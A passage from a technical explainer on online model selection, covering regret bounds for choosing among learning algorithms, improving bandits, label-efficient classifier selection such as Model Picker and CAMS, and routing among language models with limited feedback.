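
If each base algorithm's own regret is of order √n after n rounds of training, the total regret is of order √(MT/B), up to logarithmic factors. For M = 100 base algorithms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(MT/B) is 10,000 with B = 1, about 3,160 with B = 10 and 1,000 with B = 100. Latypov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

M-LCB assumes that losses come from a fixed distribution and that we know in advance how fast each base algorithm learns. It also requires the loss of every base algorithm it trains, which is realistic for forecasting or medical diagnosis, where the outcome eventually shows which predictions were right. Latypov and colleagues also suggest recommendation systems that run all their models in the background. But the news site gets only bandit feedback, so it could use M-LCB only if it had another way to score the articles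 it did not show.

### What selection cannot recover

D³RB can only handle a small number of base algorithms, M, because the term d\*M√T grows linearly with M. Even if d\* is 1, this term reaches T when M is √T, which is 1,000 base algorithms for a million episodes. Afshar and Pacchiano call this linear growth a barrier to large-scale use, and whether reinforcement learning allows slower growth is an open question. An infinite pool of learning algorithms therefore can't be used unless the engineer first narrows it down. A learner that chooses among models of the environment, such as Muehlebach and colleagues', avoids this problem because it scores every model on the same trajectory.

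A small pool does not guarantee success either. Sharma and Suggala study UCB on arms with normally distributed rewards of unknown variance, where the best setting of the exploration parameter depends on the problem. They prove that any method of choosing the setting during the game will, on some problem, have regret that stays a constant factor larger than the best setting's, however long the game lasts. They propose learning the setting from earlier, similar problems instead.

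A learner may also be unable to approach the benchmark of running one arm alone when the arms improve with use. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, proves this for *improving bandits*, where an arm's reward rises with the number of times the learner has pulled it, and each increase is no larger than the one before.

The proof uses two arms and two base algorithms, each of which always pulls one of the arms. The s-th pull of either arm pays s/T for the first T/2 pulls. After that, one arm's payoff keeps rising to 1 and the other's stays at ½. The learner cannot distinguish the arms until it has pulled one of them more than T/2 times, and by then too few rounds remain for the other arm's payoff to rise above ½. Over a million rounds, always pulling the better arm earns 500,000. A learner that commits to the wrong arm earns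 at most 375,000, so one that picks an arm at random loses 62,500 on average. No top-level learner can avoid a loss proportional to T.

This is consistent with the guarantee for D³RB. When regret is measured against the final reward of 1, even the base algorithm on the good arm has a regret coefficient of up to 540 in this example, so the bound for D³RB exceeds T.

Researchers therefore ask what fraction of the best arm's total reward a learner can earn. For k improving arms, earlier work showed that the best possible guarantee is about 1/√k, or a tenth for 100 arms. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) improves on this when arms gain most of their reward early. If every arm's reward after a fraction x of the rounds is at least √x times its final reward, the guarantee for 100 arms rises to about a fifth,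 ignoring constants.

Their algorithm draws an arm at random and pulls it as long as its reward stays above a rising threshold, then draws another. An exponent between 0 and 1 sets the shape of the threshold, and a smaller exponent makes the algorithm switch arms sooner. Blum and colleagues propose choosing the exponent from the learning curves of similar past tasks. Ravichandran tried ten exponents on the learning curves of 22 machine-learning methods on 27 datasets. The smallest exponent was best on 11 datasets and values near 1 were best on many others, but the choice made little difference on most datasets.

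## Choosing among pretrained models with little feedback

A pretrained model, unlike a base algorithm, does not improve when the learner follows it, so its record is direct evidence of its quality. That record is hard to obtain because someone may have to label an image or grade an answer before the learner knows which models were right. With large language models, generating the answers is also expensive.

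### Model Picker

Image classifiers are often cheap to run, so a learner can look at all their predictions and economize only on labels. Karimi, Rausch and colleagues (2021), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, designed an algorithm for this setting called Model Picker. There are N classifiers, and one image arrives per round. The learner sees every prediction, follows one classifier, and decides whether to pay for the true label. In round t it does the following:

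1. It gives each classifier the weight exp(−η × estimated loss), with η = √(ln N / (2t)), and follows one drawn in proportion to weight.
2. For each possible label, it computes r(1 − r), where r is the share of the weight on classifiers that would be wrong if that label were true. It requests the true label with a probability q equal to the largest of these values, or to η if η is larger. If all the classifiers agree, it makes no request.
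3. If it receives the label, it adds 1/q to the estimated loss of every classifier that was wrong.

Suppose classifiers with 60% of the weight predict "cat", those with 30% predict "dog" and those with 10% predict "fox". The values of r(1 − r) are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, so the learner requests the label with probability 0.24, the largest of the three. If the requested label is "cat", the classifiers that predicted "dog" or "fox" each get an estimated loss of 1/0.24, or about 4.2. r(1 − r) never exceeds ¼, and with 102 classifiers, η also falls below ¼ after 37 rounds. From then on, the learner requests at most about a quarter of the labels on average.

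### Why the missing labels add little regret

Dividing by q makes the estimates noisy, but the query rule limits the harm. In the regret analysis, the noise in one round adds at most η · r(1 − r)/q, where r is now the share of the weight on classifiers that really were wrong. The learner does not know r when it chooses q. But q is at least as large as r(1 − r) for every possible label, including the true one, so the round adds at most η. Over T rounds these amounts add up to √(2T ln N), and the starting weights add the same again. The expected regret is therefore at most

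2√(2T ln N).

For 102 classifiers and 10,000 images, this bound is 608 mistakes, four times the bound for exponential weights with every label. An older method requests each label with a fixed probability ε and has a bound of √(2T ln N / ε), which is 878 if it requests 12% of the labels.

Model Picker also limits how many labels it requests. The largest r(1 − r) never exceeds the share of the weight on classifiers that are wrong, so the learner requests many labels only when it would often be wrong itself. Karimi and colleagues prove that, if at least two classifiers disagree in every round, the expected number of requests is at most 5√(T ln N) + 2L\* for large enough T, where L\* is the number of mistakes the best classifier makes. If that classifier is wrong on 18% of the 10,000 images, the limit is about 4,700 labels. Model Picker can therefore request many labels when every classifier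 in the pool is bad.

In tests, Model Picker needed far fewer labels than this. The largest pool had 102 classifiers, with accuracies from 50% to 82%, for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Over streams of 10,000 images, Model Picker identified the best classifier with 90% confidence using 13% of the labels. On four datasets, the best competing method needed 1.2 to 2.5 times as many labels as Model Picker to reach confidence levels of 92% to 97%. The researchers scaled each method's query probability to make all methods use the same number of labels, so the version of Model Picker they tested was not exactly the one in the theorem.

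They also prove that the chance of naming the wrong classifier falls almost exponentially with √T, but this bound is too loose to explain the results. If the best of 102 classifiers is 2 percentage points more accurate than its closest rival, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of images, the bound falls to 10% only after about 20 million images.

### Different models for different inputs

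Model Picker selects one classifier to use throughout, although one may be better on photographs of animals and another on vehicles. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection*, extended it to policies that choose a classifier after seeing the input. Their algorithm, CAMS, runs exponential weights over these policies, plus one policy for each classifier that always chooses that classifier. One label is enough to score every classifier, and therefore every policy, so the regret bound again depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm.

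On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Liu and colleagues used 80 classifiers and 85 policies. CAMS reached the same accuracy as the strongest competing method with less than 10% of the labels. In a medical test, 11 of the 17 policies gave advice that was random or bad by design, but CAMS still needed about 20% fewer labels than the best competitor. Without any policies to choose from, it performed about as well as Model Picker.

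The guarantee is weaker than these results. Against an adversary, the regret bound grows like √T in good cases and T^(3/4) in bad ones. For the CIFAR-10 pool and 10,000 images, the bound is at least 6,900 mistakes even in the most favorable case.

### From labels to written answers

*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces Online LLM Picker, which applies the method to language models. An annotator supplies a reference answer on request, and a model's loss depends on how much its answer differs from the reference. Text has no fixed list of labels for the query rule to try, so the learner treats each model's answer in turn as the reference and computes how much the losses would vary. It multiplies the largest result by a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, so it makes fewer requests once one model is clearly ahead.

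Turrin and colleagues tested it on ten datasets with more than 130 language models in all. It needed up to 72% fewer reference answers than competing methods to find the best model or one nearly as good. The argument behind Model Picker's regret bound does not directly apply to it, because the true reference may differ from every model's answer and the extra factor can lower the query probability below the level that the argument requires.

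The method reduces only the number of references requested. Every model must still answer every prompt before the learner can decide whether to request a reference, so 100 models and 10,000 prompts require a million answers.

### One answer per prompt

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* studies a learner that chooses among K language models over T rounds but can request feedback, from a person or a stronger language model, only m times. The paper describes each prompt by d numerical features and assumes that a model's expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights for each model. It compares the learner with the best model for each prompt, which is a more demanding benchmark than a single model used for all prompts.

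In the bandit version, the learner sends each prompt to the model with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward. With T prompts and m feedback requests in total, the learner requests feedback on one of a model's answered prompts each time that model has answered T/m prompts since its last feedback. For 60,000 prompts and 1,000 requests, each model gets feedback once every 60 answers, so a model that answers half of all prompts gets half of the feedback.

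The learner requests feedback on the past prompt that would most increase the determinant of a matrix summarizing the feedback so far. Suppose there are two features, one for coding and one for medicine, and the matrix has 50 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 100. Feedback on another coding prompt would raise it to 51 × 2 = 102, and feedback on a medical prompt would raise it to 50 × 3 = 150, so the learner chooses the medical prompt.

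Under full information, each request reveals how all K models would have done on a prompt. The regret bounds are

- Õ(dT/√m) under full information, and
- Õ(dT√(K/m)) under bandit feedback.

In both cases the learner's estimation errors shrink like 1/√m, and the learner can lose about that much on each of the T prompts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds fall below T only when m exceeds d² under full information and Kd² under bandit feedback.

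For K = 6 models, d = 40 features and T = 60,000 prompts, these thresholds are 1,600 and 9,600 requests. With m = 20,000 requests, the two bounds are about 17,000 and 41,600. An experiment with the same values used Nectar, a dataset of prompts with answers from several models, in which GPT-4 has judged the answers. The table shows the average regret over five runs. The simpler "current prompt" method requests feedback only on the prompt that has just arrived.

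| Requests, m | Full information, past prompts | Full information, current prompt | Bandit, past prompts | Bandit, current prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Under bandit feedback, looking back lowered regret by about a quarter at the larger budgets. Under full information it made little difference, and the simpler method had lower regret at 1,000 requests. An adversary could defeat the simpler method by sending unusual prompts only between requests, but the prompts in Nectar apparently did not follow that pattern.

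Full information has an advantage beyond revealing six rewards at a time. After 1,000 requests, the full-information learner had observed 6,000 rewards, and its regret was less than half that of the bandit learner after observing 20,000. A likely reason is that the bandit learner has to send prompts to a model to learn about it, even when another model looks better.

The best possible dependence on K is unsettled. The paper gives a lower bound of order TK/√m for the bandit version. This lower bound cannot hold for pools much larger than d² models, because it would exceed the upper bound.

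### Low-rank structure in embedding models

Dai and colleagues' recommendation service also calls one model per query, but it can use what is known about how embedding models work. Each of M models converts queries and items into lists of s numbers and favors items whose lists match the query's. The query therefore affects the reward twice, because it determines which items a model recommends and also how good each item is. Dai and colleagues show that a model's expected reward is approximately a term common to all models plus

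qᵀWq,

where q is the query as a list of numbers and W is a matrix specific to the model. They compete with policies that choose a model with probability proportional to the exponential of such a quadratic score.

If q has 768 numbers, W has about 295,000 adjustable entries. But W's *rank*, the number of independent directions it uses, is at most 2s, so for s = 20, about 31,000 numbers are enough to describe it. The HPG algorithm updates the matrices in a way that favors low rank, and it does not need s in advance. Its bound is of order s√(MT), compared with 768√(MT) for a standard method that does not use the low-rank structure.

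For eight models and a million queries, √(MT) is about 2,830. The standard bound is 2.2 million, which guarantees nothing, while the new bound is about 57,000 for s = 20. The improvement depends on s being small. Many small embedding models produce lists of 384 numbers, and with s = 384 the new bound is also above a million.

With M models, HPG takes on the order of 768² × M operations per query. For eight models, that is about 4.7 million, which is practical. A general-purpose method for the same update could take about 10²³ operations.

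The bound covers only *linearized* regret, which treats the loss as if it changed linearly from the learner's current matrices to the best ones. The real loss is curved in a way that can make this approximation poor, so a learner with low linearized regret may still do much worse than the best policy. Whether HPG also has low ordinary regret is an open question.

Dai and colleagues tested the quadratic policies on 97,345 shopping queries with eight embedding models. The best single model fell short of the average reward from choosing the best model for every query by 0.035, the best policy with linear scores by 0.030, and the best quadratic policy by 0.011. This supports the quadratic form, but part of the improvement may come from having far more parameters. Because the comparison uses the best policy of each kind, it does not show how quickly HPG would find them.

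### How large the pools are

According to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), Hugging Face, a website for sharing pretrained models, hosted more than 1.9 million of them. Studies of routing compare very few models. In *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback*, Zou, Zeng and Zuo (2026) used four of the 18 language models in their dataset, each the best at one of four tasks. They cited earlier studies with two, four and six models to show that four is a normal number. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a router that learned online to choose among 16 open models.

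| Study | Models in the pool | Models that run on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | 102 | All |
| Liu and colleagues | 80 | All |
| Turrin and colleagues | More than 130 across all tests | All |
| Router in the 2026 survey | 16 | One |
| *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, bandit version | 6 | One |
| Zou and colleagues | 4 | One |

Model Picker's regret bound grows slowly with the size of the pool. For 10,000 images, going from 102 classifiers to 1.9 million raises the bound only from 608 mistakes to 1,075. But the learner would have to compute 19 billion predictions. Identifying the best classifier would also be much harder, because a pool that large is likely to contain many near-ties. Near-ties add little regret, since the second-best classifier then makes almost as few mistakes as the best.

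The results for one answer per prompt do not scale in this way. With 40 features and 1,000 language models, the bandit bound is informative only after about 1.6 million feedback requests. Even a random sample of 299 models, enough to aim for the best 1%, would need about 478,000 requests. Low-rank structure reduces how much the learner must find out about each model, but not the number of models, so it does not remove this problem.

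To avoid testing every model, a learner must assume that some of them are alike. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses this assumption to find a language model that suits a particular user. The user compares answers from two models at a time. A *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, links the estimated values of similar models, so a preference for one model also raises the estimates for others like it, including models the user has never tried. This can save many comparisons if the similarity measure is accurate, but with a poor measure the method may rule out a good model because it is rated similar to a bad one.

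### Adding new models

A deployed router also has to handle models that appear after it has started. *OrcaRouter* (2026) keeps its pool fixed within each interval and lets the operator add, remove or update models between intervals. The router first learns from offline data that include scores for every model. The operator can then freeze it or let it keep learning from bandit feedback.

*Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) analyzes a similar arrangement. N models arrive over T queries, but a service can run at most D of them at a time and can change its selection only at the start of each of J stages. The paper's algorithm, StageRoute, selects models using the highest quality and lowest cost plausible given the data, so a promising new model can replace a proven one. Within a stage, it divides the queries among the selected models, subject to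 a budget and limits on how many queries each model can take.

The regret is at most of order

√(DJT) + NT/(DJ),

leaving out logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning about D models in each of J stages. The second is the cost of discovering good newcomers. Trying N models, D at a time, takes N/D stages of T/J queries each, and the service may be missing the best model all that time. Shorter stages reduce this wait but increase the first term.

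For a million queries, 100 models and room for ten at a time, the two terms are equal at about 215 stages of 4,650 queries each, and their sum is about 93,000. With 1,000 models, the service would need to change its selection every 1,000 queries, and the sum would be about 200,000. At the best number of stages, regret grows like T^(2/3), and Li and Li prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The analysis assumes that each model's average quality stays the same, so it does not cover cases where a provider changes a model without renaming it.
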